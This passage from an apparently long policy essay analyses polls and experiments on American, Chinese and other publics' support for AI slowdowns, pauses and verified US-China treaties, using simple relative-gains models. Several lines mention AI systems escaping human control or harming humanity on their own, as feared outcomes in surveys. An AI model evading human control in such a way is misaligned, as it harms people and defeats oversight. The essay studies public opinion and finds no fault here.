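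Politico's respondents are the hardest to interpret because so many saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split on slowing down. A high r is one possible reason. But Politico described an American slowdown that might leave the country behind, and some respondents may have doubted that it would make anyone safer. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if both countries race, 9% if only the United States slows down, and 2% if both do. Slowing down alone would then give up much of the lead to reduce the risk by one percentage point. A person with r = 0 could reasonably refuse, even though they would give up a great deal to prevent a disaster that would harm both countries.

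The Change Research majority for slowing China's AI is a better sign of a positive r, because the policy directly targets China's progress. But Swartz mentions no cost to Americans when describing it, and voters may have wanted to slow China because they feared its weapons. A pollster could learn more by asking whether voters would still want to slow China's AI if doing so made American AI less safe, for instance because the two countries stopped sharing information about accidents.

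## Support for slowing, pausing or making an agreement with China

The Politico poll that Goddard summarised concerned a slowdown that might leave the United States behind. Some of the people who objected might accept the same slowdown if China had to slow down too, but a question about one country acting alone can't show who they are. Public debate often fails to distinguish between a slowdown by one country and a slowdown by both. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. An American who agrees with them could have any of four policies in mind.

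| Proposal | What the United States would do | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral slowdown | Develop AI more slowly | Nothing |
| Unilateral pause or ban | Stop developing some kinds of AI | Nothing |
| Mutual slowdown | Develop AI more slowly | The same |
| Verified treaty | Accept limits and let others check them | The same |

Support for a slowdown could rise or fall as China takes on more obligations. A person who fears Chinese competition may prefer a mutual slowdown to a unilateral one, while someone else may want Congress to slow American companies down but oppose any agreement with the Chinese government.

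### Slowing down alone

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults in a national poll what AI companies in the United States should do, and offered four answers. Of these adults, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

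Many people also accept slower progress as a side effect of safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, also from September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. That question measures dissatisfaction with the pace, and some dissatisfied people may still oppose a government slowdown.

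Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in the United States, so we can't tell what respondents who favoured slowing down expected Chinese companies to do. Some may have assumed that other countries would follow the United States in slowing down, in which case they were supporting a mutual slowdown. Others may have expected China to continue at full speed and still wanted American companies to slow down. In Quinnipiac's poll 77% wanted to slow down or stop, while Politico's respondents, who had to consider falling behind, were split. This suggests that many of Quinnipiac's respondents had not considered falling behind or did not expect it, although the two questions differed in other ways.

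Whether it makes sense to slow down alone also depends on which danger people fear from AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. A Chinese system that escaped control would harm Americans along with everyone else, so an American slowdown would remove only part of that danger. If the danger is misuse, slower American development might keep some tools from criminals, but it might also leave the country less able to defend itself against a hostile government. People with either fear therefore have a reason to want China included in any slowdown.

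### Pausing alone

Poll results on a pause or ban appear to conflict even more than those on safety and the lead. Support ranges from 21% to 68%, and much of the difference comes from the alternatives each poll offered.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in October 2025. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults for the survey (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Institute reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both, even though a complete pause would rule out slow development. Many respondents probably approved of anything more cautious than the present approach, and might have chosen regulation if they'd had to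 pick one.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and an alternative. The ban would cover AI systems more powerful than today's and last until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

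The standards were meant to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, so they may have addressed many voters' reasons for wanting a ban without giving up future products. Someone who doubts that companies could meet such standards would have more reason to choose the ban.

| Proposal | What else respondents could choose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on advanced AI until proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | They could support several approaches | 64% |
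| Ban on more powerful AI until proven safe (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
| The same ban (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac) | Slow down, or two other answers | 30% |

About two-thirds of respondents support a pause when they can't choose a milder form of caution, and between a fifth and a third do when they can. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in a pause, found 30% support, close to the lower figure from the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution.

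Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports higher support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. Some supporters may want to ban superintelligence but let companies keep improving today's systems. The 68% figure is weak evidence unless we know who paid for the poll and how it described the bill.

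Voters are also wary of superintelligence when pollsters ask about it separately. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters that Bryson Gillette published under its own name in October 2026. The firm defined superintelligent AI as a system that outsmarts people in almost every field, including strategy, persuasion and science. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

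A voter could oppose companies building superintelligence without supporting a ban. They might want the government to build it instead, or dislike the idea but think American companies must go ahead because Chinese ones will. But people who expect to lose control of superintelligence have little reason to care which country builds it first, because both countries would lose. For them, a ban on American companies alone would leave much of the danger in place.

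Support was higher in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Yet 66% of all voters surveyed preferred standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, so at least 48% gave both answers. These voters may think that companies can safely improve AI for a long time before it becomes smarter than humans. The answers could also differ because the Institute asked voters only to agree or disagree about smarter-than-human AI, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative.

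### What changes when China slows down too

A person who minds China's gains has a strong reason to oppose slowing down alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a mutual slowdown. Suppose a mutual slowdown makes each country lose 3 units of benefit from AI but gain 5 from avoiding accidents. Each country then gains 2 overall. A person who subtracts r times China's gain from their own country's gain values this outcome at 2 − 2r, which is positive for any r below 1 and zero for someone who cares only about the gap between the two countries (r = 1).

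Now suppose only the United States slows down. It still loses 3 in benefits, but the risk falls much less, so the extra safety is worth only 1 to each country. The United States ends up 2 worse off and China 1 better off. A person with weight r values this outcome at −2 − r, so even someone with r = 0 would oppose slowing down, and people who mind China's gains would oppose it more strongly.

Relative gains become a problem again if a mutual slowdown makes one country lose more than the other. An American who thinks the United States would otherwise pull ahead may expect it to lose 4 in benefits and China to lose 2, leaving the United States with an overall gain of 1 and China with a gain of 3. The slowdown is then worth 1 − 3r to this person, who accepts it only if r is below a third. An American who thinks China is ahead might expect China to lose more, and like the slowdown better for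 that reason.

These differences make a mutual slowdown worth asking about, but American pollsters have rarely done so. The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with American allies on international safety standards. Democrats were slightly more supportive (55%) than Republicans (49%). China is not an American ally, so some supporters may have wanted common standards to compete with it.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides indirect evidence. It found that 43% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on American competition with China over the next ten years, 5% expected a positive effect, 22% expected equal good and bad effects, and 30% were unsure. Republicans (40%) were almost as pessimistic as Democrats (47%). Those who expected a negative effect may have thought that the United States would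 fall behind, or that the rivalry would become more dangerous. A mutual slowdown might appeal to people with either worry, but the survey did not ask about one.

The most careful recent study of international rules also omits China's part in them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries in December 2025. People chose between pairs of proposals with randomly combined features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and they put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and relied on national or international rules.

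The 2,012 American respondents clearly preferred safety over innovation, and government authority over company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across all seven countries, people preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for workplaces or policing. They may have thought that a country gains little from restraining its own weapons if its enemies don't restrain theirs.

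Respondents' average indifference is hard to interpret because "international" could mean the United Nations, an agreement among allies, or a deal with China, and an American who wanted one might have rejected another. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary which countries would take part or whether anyone could check that they obeyed the rules, so their results can't separate these two concerns, which are the most likely to affect an agreement with China.

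### An experiment on the arms race

In one older experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about cooperation with China by name, years before most of them had used a chatbot. According to the report's chapter on China (Center for the Governance of AI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*), every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China both spending billions of dollars on AI systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations.

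A comparison group read nothing more, while the other three groups each also read a different short news article. One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

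Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should make a serious effort to cooperate with China and avert those dangers, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research between laboratories or a commitment to common safety standards.

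On average, Americans weakly agreed with both the statement supporting more military investment and the one supporting cooperation. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment. They may have wanted the United States to negotiate from a strong position, or to have protection if talks failed.

None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation. The only clear effect was that Musk's warning reduced support for military investment, so people who read it ended up preferring cooperation to investment. Hawking's appeal to common humanity had no clear effect, even though it came with the same warning about war. The nationalist article didn't make people more hostile to cooperation, perhaps because every group had already read about Chinese spending on weapons.

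The chapter reports that Musk's warning decreased agreement by 27%, while the executive summary from the Center for the Governance of AI calls the effect slight. Both could be right, because a small shift in an average rating can look large as a percentage, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on trade agreements. The effect of Musk's warning could also be partly due to chance, since it was one result among three messages and two statements.

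The statement on cooperation is unusual because it mentions a cost in relative terms. People who agreed with it accepted that the United States would give up some of its advantages. This suggests that r is modest, at least among people who expected to avoid a serious danger in return. But the statement combined joint research with safety standards, and someone might welcome common standards but object to American researchers helping a Chinese laboratory.

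### Treaties and inspections

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely, while people kept using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other. Governments could, for example, license the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, or require hardware that confirms how companies use them.

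The closest evidence on public support comes from a University of Maryland survey of Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. After considering arguments on both sides, including that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons, 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards a treaty that would ban their development and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Support was similar among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%). Overall support was down from 81% in 2024.

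This is good evidence that Americans can support a treaty after hearing that rivals might exploit it. They might be less willing to limit AI in general. Few people expect autonomous weapons to improve their own lives, whereas a limit on AI training could delay new medicines or more useful software. The survey also didn't name the enemies, and respondents might have been more doubtful about a treaty whose success depended on China. The survey doesn't show how much the enforcement agency mattered, because every respondent considered a treaty that included one.

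Inspections could make a treaty less popular, because China will want to inspect American data centres if Americans may inspect Chinese ones. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 69% of likely voters in ten closely contested House districts gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of enemies. Some of them might regard Chinese inspectors as spies. A method that counted chips without revealing what companies ran on them might worry these voters less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

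### Whether China would keep its word

If China secretly broke an agreement, only the United States would be slowing down. A person who does not mind Chinese gains at all (r = 0) could still reject an agreement because they think China might break it.

In the earlier example, a mutual slowdown made each country 2 better off, while a slowdown by the United States alone made it 2 worse off and China 1 better off. An American with r = 0 will accept the agreement only if they think China is more than 50% likely to comply, because at 50% their expected gain is zero.

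Suppose inspectors would discover any cheating a quarter of the way through the agreed period, and the United States would then stop slowing down. If China cheated, the United States would lose 0.5 instead of 2, and China would gain 0.25 instead of 1. The chance of compliance a person needs to accept the agreement depends on both r and the inspections.

| r | Chance of compliance needed without inspections | With inspections |
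|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 50% | Above 20% |
| 0.5 | Above 71% | Above 38% |
| 1 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Inspections help people with r = 0 or a moderate r, because they limit how far China can get ahead by cheating. They can't persuade a person with r = 1, who gains nothing even if both countries comply fully. The table also understates what inspections could do, because China might be less likely to cheat if it expected to be caught.

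Most Americans seem to doubt that China would comply with an AI agreement. In the 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an international agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% trusted the party a great deal, although 16% of Generation Z did. Respondents had just read a warning that China might take the lead, and the question named the party instead of the country. A more neutral survey would probably find less distrust, but distrust would have to be far lower to change the conclusion that many Americans are sceptical.

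Half of the voters surveyed still preferred limits on American AI at the end of the survey, and 74% distrusted the Chinese Communist Party, so at least 24% must have held both views. They may think American AI is dangerous enough to need limits whatever China does.

The survey also left out inspections. People who don't trust China to keep a promise might still accept a treaty that makes cheating hard to hide. The Maryland survey suggests many people would, as long as the treaty covers something they already dislike.

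Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were less pessimistic about cooperation, though the question was different. They estimated how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on each of several problems. The average estimates ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties to 48% for making AI systems' goals match human values. A person might think the two governments could agree on a safety standard and still expect one of them to break it.

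People who say they distrust China may also have other reasons for opposing an agreement. "They would cheat" is a more respectable objection than "I want us to be ahead", and someone with a high r may sincerely hold both. If distrust is the real reason, reliable inspections should raise support. If support stays low even among people who believe the inspections would work, that would suggest they care about relative gains or dislike the limits themselves.

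### A question that would measure support for mutual limits

A survey experiment could measure these effects separately. Everyone would read about a proposal for a two-year halt to training AI systems more powerful than today's that would cost the American economy $100 billion. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the proposal.

| Version | China's part | Checks | Cost to China |
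|---|---|---|---|
| A | China continues as before | None | Nothing |
| B | China promises to stop too | None | $100 billion |
| C | China promises to stop too | Inspectors in both countries, and either may resume if the other cheats | $100 billion |
| D | China promises to stop too | The same as in version C | $50 billion |

Any increase in support from version A to version B would show how much a Chinese promise matters to people, and any further increase in version C would show the effect of being able to check that promise. Versions C and D have the same American cost and the same inspections, so lower support for version D would mean that people object to China losing less than the United States. Some might object because the terms seem unfair and others because China would become relatively stronger, so the researchers would need a version that costs China $150 billion to find out whether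 people want the United States to come out ahead.

Respondents should also say how likely they think China is to comply. If they expect China to cheat even with inspectors present, low support for version C would reflect doubts about the inspectors as well as opinions about the treaty. Respondents should also be able to choose mandatory safety standards instead of a pause, because the AI Policy Institute found that offering this option cut support for a ban by two-thirds.

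Such a survey would need about 4,800 people, or 1,200 for each of the four versions in the table, to detect a difference of 4 percentage points between two versions. That is nearly five times as many people as the AI Policy Institute interviewed in June 2026, and it would cost more than adding one question about China to an existing poll. Comparing only versions A and C would still be useful, and an ordinary sample of 1,000 could reveal a large difference between them.

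## How Chinese citizens and other publics answer

An agreement on AI needs China's consent as well as America's. China has no competitive national elections, but its government pays some attention to public opinion. In 2018 it asked for public comments on how to respond to American tariff threats, and it cited public support when it retaliated (Steinberg and Tan 2022, *Public responses to foreign protectionism*). Pollsters have asked Chinese citizens about AI much less than they have asked Americans, so most of the evidence concerns trade and China's place in the world.

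### Shared leadership or Chinese dominance

In the spring of 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center surveyed 1,002 people in mainland China by phoning random mobile numbers. They found that 90% wanted China to take an active part in world affairs. When asked about its role, 48% wanted China to share leadership with other countries and 41% wanted it to be dominant. When the Council last asked Americans about their own country, in 2023, 66% chose shared leadership and 22% chose dominance.

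An agreement that left the two countries level might disappoint the 41%. But their answers don't show what they would give up for dominance, because the question included no trade-off, and some may expect a dominant China to be richer and safer.

Few Chinese respondents wanted their country to focus on holding the United States back. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that 15% wanted China to work mainly on limiting American power, 23% preferred friendly cooperation, and 61% wanted some of each. Yet only 17% called the United States a friend.

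People who thought the United States had the stronger economy were more likely than average to favour cooperation (32%), while those who thought China was stronger were more likely than average to favour limiting American power (25%). We would expect the opposite if fear of American power were the main reason for wanting to limit it. Perhaps people who see the United States as stronger expect a confrontation to hurt China more. They could mind American gains just as much and still think it unwise to act on it.

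These opinions can change quickly. On 12 May 2025, partway through the interviews, the two governments announced a tariff truce. Support for friendly cooperation was 18% before the announcement and 28% after, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. The truce may not have caused all of the increase, because interviewers tried each number up to eight times and the people they reached late may have differed from those they reached early.

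The following winter, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults online for the Carter Center and Emory University. They report in *Threat and Opportunity* that 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in the summer. But 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, so at least 41% held both views.

### Would Chinese citizens accept a loss?

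The same survey provides a little evidence on sacrifice. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* describes the Chinese public as ready to make sacrifices for a balanced trade deal. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that Zeller told an Asia Society audience that Chinese people see a world led by two powers and expect the United States to treat them accordingly. This sounds more like the objection to an unfair share than a wish to be ahead, because equal terms would satisfy it.

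*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) suggests that many Chinese people would accept losses to retaliate against the United States. In this online survey of 2,000 people by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 85% supported countermeasures when the United States raised tariffs, although about half thought the trade war hurt both countries. At least 30% must therefore have supported countermeasures while believing the trade war hurt China. The most common reason for supporting countermeasures was national dignity, ahead of protecting industries and gaining leverage in negotiations. But respondents were reacting to American tariffs, and might not have wanted to start such a conflict.

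### Retaliation and a general turn against openness

Steinberg and Tan tested this kind of response in three online experiments, each with about 3,000 Chinese respondents. Everyone rated whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (increase them a lot) to 10 (decrease them a lot). Before answering, randomly chosen groups read a reminder that the United States had raised its own barriers.

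| Date | Average support for open trade, without and with the reminder | Share wanting more barriers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 → 5.9 | 13% → 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 53% → 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 4.5 → 3.6 | 52% → 70% |

The reminder had a similar effect in all three surveys, even though the trade war had escalated between the first two and the United States had changed presidents before the third. In the second survey, some respondents read that American tariffs fell most heavily on China, and others read that the tariffs fell on all major trading partners. Both texts lowered support, and the difference between their effects was small enough to be due to chance.

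In two parallel experiments on technology, respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. American limits on selling advanced chips to China could plausibly make joint work on AI safety less popular too, although such work differs from business cooperation.

Steinberg and Tan distinguish two reactions. "Direct reciprocity" means treating a country as it has treated you, for example by raising tariffs on American goods after an American tariff. "Generalised reciprocity" means becoming less cooperative with everyone after one country's bad behaviour. A Chinese citizen might react this way after concluding that nobody follows free-trade rules any more, or that depending on any foreign supplier is risky.

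To separate them, the third survey also asked about barriers against the United States specifically. The reminder lowered support for trade in general by 0.9 points, but support for trade with the United States by only 0.17. Steinberg and Tan used mediation analysis to estimate that attitudes to American trade accounted for about 9% of the fall in support for trade in general. They attribute much of the rest to generalised reciprocity, although they did not measure that motive directly.

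The 9% estimate may be too low. Without the reminder, average support for trade with the United States was only 2.6 out of 10, so many people had little room to become more hostile. Respondents also answered the general question first, which can affect such estimates. Steinberg and Tan calculate that even in an extreme case, reversing the order would have raised the share to less than 40%.

Neither reaction requires a desire for relative gains. Someone with a high relative-gains weight, r, would welcome a barrier that hurt the United States more than China, whatever the Americans had done. But people who reciprocate want the barrier only because the Americans imposed one first, and they might join a mutual slowdown of AI as long as the United States kept its side. The effect doesn't seem to require rivalry, since a reminder of American tariffs also reduced support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage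 points in Argentina, which hardly competes with the United States for world leadership. This fits the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which Chinese respondents reacted less than Americans to a forecast that another country would overtake their own.

### Wanting a trade surplus

A preference for trade surpluses looks more like a concern for relative gains, because one country's surplus with another is the other's deficit. For *Why Mercantilism?*, Zhang and Zu (2025) surveyed about 3,500 people each in China and the United States in mid-2025. They classed 54% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans as "mercantilist", meaning that those respondents rated exports more than one point above imports.

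Zhang and Zu then gave randomly chosen groups one of four arguments for a trade surplus: that it brings wealth, jobs, security or prestige. None clearly changed the trade balance people wanted in either country. Three made Americans somewhat keener on exports, but none clearly affected Chinese respondents' views of exports. People's existing attitudes mattered more. In both countries, nationalists were more likely to want a surplus. Zero-sum belief was associated with wanting a larger surplus among Chinese respondents but not among Americans.

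In a further experiment, people chose between packages of trade policies. Americans tended to favour restricting imports, while Chinese respondents tended to favour promoting exports. Promoting exports can hurt foreign competitors, but many people probably support it because it creates jobs at home. A Chinese worker whose factory sells abroad, for example, can want a trade surplus even with r = 0. The survey therefore doesn't show that more Chinese than Americans want the other country to lose.

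### AI risk, regulation and cooperation

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked the most direct questions about AI, but they surveyed an unusual group, 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, 80% of these students expected AI to do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it, and 17% thought it could threaten human survival.

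Of the students, 35% also supported pausing large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months, while 43% opposed it. A worldwide pause would bind American companies too, so this is close to a question about a mutual slowdown rather than a pause by China alone. Some students who opposed it may have doubted that the Americans would comply. Others may have wanted China to catch up, since a pause preserves any lead another country has.

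The simplest explanation is that they saw little danger to avoid. Suppose a student thinks that a mutual slowdown would cost each country 3 units of benefit from AI and make each only 1 unit safer. Each country then loses 2 units overall, and a student who puts weight r on the other country's loss values the result at −2 + 2r. That is negative for any r below 1, so the student would oppose the slowdown even with no wish to beat the United States.

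Chinese adults in general also seem to worry more about competition than about losing control of AI. In the survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy, 30% rated uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI as a high or very high threat to China, and 60% said the same of strategic competition with the United States. By average score, uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of 17 threats. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields ranked seventh, which suggests that Chinese citizens might more readily support an agreement on misuse than one on loss of control.

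Support for regulating AI is stronger than support for pausing its development. Corvino and Li cite an earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, in which 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large AI models used in social services, but only 27% wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, China was among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI. The 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred government authority to company authority, and national rules to international ones. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

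Working with the United States might still be popular. Corvino and Li asked whether AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 61% of the students disagreed. Many of them probably thought cooperation was necessary, but a student who believed AI would be unsafe either way should also have disagreed. Students who think cooperation is necessary also might not accept American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

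### How far to trust these answers

People in China may hesitate to criticise official policy in a survey because they can't be sure who will see their answers. *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (The Star, 2025) reports that the researchers who ran the 2025 telephone survey suspected this. Respondents named Russia and North Korea as China's closest friends, which Yawei Liu of the Carter Center said "counters common sense in China". Corvino and Li promised students anonymity but needed their WeChat accounts to pay them. They warn that the students' support for regulation and cooperation matches the government's position.

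Self-censorship should push answers towards what respondents think the official line is, so answers that depart from it are more informative. Chinese officials have lately spoken of a "shared future for mankind", yet 41% of respondents chose Chinese dominance. Self-censorship probably didn't inflate that figure, unless respondents thought a patriotic answer was the safest.

Censorship also affects what people sincerely believe by limiting what they read. The Tsinghua institute asked respondents to rate the United States out of 100, after giving some of them negative news reports and others positive ones. The average rating was 41 among those who read nothing, 35 after negative reports and 48 after positive ones. Chinese opinion of an agreement might therefore depend heavily on how state media covered it.

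The samples may also not represent the Chinese public. Steinberg and Tan's online respondents were younger and better educated than the population. The Carter Center and the Tsinghua institute set quotas to match traits such as age, sex and region, but quotas have the same limits as weighting volunteers' answers. Calling random phone numbers avoids that problem, but the 1,002 people who agreed to talk to a stranger about foreign policy may have been unusual too.

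Random assignment makes experiments more reliable because a general tendency to give safe answers should affect every group equally. It doesn't help if the text participants read changes which answer seems safe, as a reminder of American tariffs might. Steinberg and Tan checked whether propaganda influenced their results. The state newspaper's coverage of trade varied greatly between their surveys, but the effect of the reminder hardly did, and people who followed the news more didn't generally react more strongly. These checks make propaganda an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but they can't show whether people hid their views.

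A list experiment could help with that. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should let American inspectors check its AI data centres". If the two groups agree with 2.1 and 2.5 statements on average, the difference suggests that about 40% agree with the sensitive one, without anyone having revealed their own view. But with 500 people in each group, that estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. The Chicago Council, the Carter Center, the Tsinghua institute and Corvino and Li don't report using this method.

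### Other countries

Many people outside China and the United States think China is ahead in AI. In 2026, Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that clear majorities in 11 countries put China ahead of the United States. "Majorities" may be too strong, because the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as at least 40%. These answers don't show whether respondents care who wins.

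For most of these publics, the United States and China are both foreign countries, so their stake is mostly in how much they themselves gain or lose, rather than in which of the two is ahead. Suppose a mutual slowdown makes every country 5 units safer, but the United States and China each lose 3 units of AI's benefits while Brazil, with its smaller AI industry, loses only 1. Brazil gains 4 overall and the two leaders gain 2 each, so Brazilians benefit in both absolute and relative terms. This may be one reason why, as Lundgren and Tallberg found, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules to national ones, while American and Chinese respondents did not.

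Countries with dangerous neighbours have a more obvious reason to care about relative gains. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Overall support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries. The defence system had the least support in all nine countries, including China, which makes it a promising subject for a shared limit.

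In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Trust in China had no clear association with support anywhere, even in Taiwan and the United States. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected their enemies to have it. Jungherr and colleagues can't confirm that explanation from a single survey, and they did not ask respondents to weigh their country's gain against a rival's. That question would matter most in Taiwan, where people could gain from a safety agreement and still oppose it if it narrowed the military gap between China and the United States.

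## What officials, experts and AI researchers prefer

Officials would decide whether to discuss AI safety with the other country, experts would advise them, and AI researchers would tell them which limits are technically possible. These elites could reject an agreement that most voters would accept. But there is much less evidence about them than about voters, and no published survey seems to have asked American officials or legislators how much American benefit they would give up to hold China back. We therefore can't estimate their relative-gains weight, r, even roughly.

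### Why elites are hard to survey

Officials are hard to survey, partly because there are so few of them. Congress has 535 voting members. If a tenth of them responded, a result near 50% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Officials are also busy and may fear that a candid answer will leak.

Researchers therefore often survey people close to government instead. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2019) reports that executive-branch officials and congressional staff have become harder to recruit for the Chicago Council's surveys of "opinion leaders". The 2018 survey included 181 people who worked at think tanks, 45% of whom had served in government, and 212 academics, 37% of whom had. But former officials may speak more freely than current ones.

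Researchers can reach senior officials. *Policymaker Report 2022* (Peterson, Powers and colleagues, 2023) describes three surveys of them by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project. The latest was in 2022, before most of the current disputes over advanced AI. Chinese officials are probably harder to survey, because they are under more pressure than ordinary citizens to repeat government policy. A Carnegie Endowment project (2013) set out to compare elites and publics in both countries, but it is now too old to be much use on AI.

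### Foreign-policy experts

For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign-policy professionals between August and October 2023. Most worked at think tanks or other non-profits, and only 3% worked for the government, though 43% had some government experience. Nearly three-quarters leaned towards the Democrats, so Cerny and Truex weighted the answers to match the balance of parties in the Washington area. The table shows the weighted answers of the 273 people who were told their responses were anonymous.

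| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US should cooperate with the Chinese government on issues of shared concern | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, the US and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the US | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| US universities should restrict Chinese students' access | 17% | 20% | 63% |
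| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% |

These experts disliked China, rating it 33 out of 100 on average, close to the 26 the general public gave it in a 2024 Chicago Council survey. But most supported some cooperation, and only a third wanted rapid containment.

Neither answer is enough to work out r, and the same is true of similar questions put to voters. The statement on containment also doesn't separate a wish to be ahead from a concern for security.

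The survey may also understate support for containment. Only 6.3% of the 7,841 people invited took part, and the invitations came from the Carter Center, where Cerny worked at the time. Cerny and Truex say they have both been publicly associated with less confrontational views on China. If half of the experts supported containment but were half as likely as the others to reply, a third of respondents would support it, which is about what the survey found.

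The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asked American "thought leaders" what US security strategy towards China should emphasise. CSIS reports that 81% chose cooperation with allies even if it harmed relations with China, and 4% chose cooperation with China. Respondents could name only one priority, so many of the 81% may have wanted some cooperation with China too.

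Carnegie Endowment's *Decoupling Highlights*, a summary of a 2022 report on technology policy, sorts Washington's experts and officials into camps. "Cooperationists", who think both countries clearly benefit from technology ties, had lost most of their influence. The main debate was between "centrists", who see both shared and conflicting interests, and "restrictionists", who think the relationship is zero-sum and favours China. According to the summary, many national security officials are restrictionists.

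If that is right, some of the officials most likely to handle an AI agreement hold a zero-sum belief and could want to cut technology ties even with r = 0. But the summary does not give the size of each camp, and someone who sees trade in chips as zero-sum may still think that both countries would benefit from preventing an AI accident.

### AI researchers and company leaders

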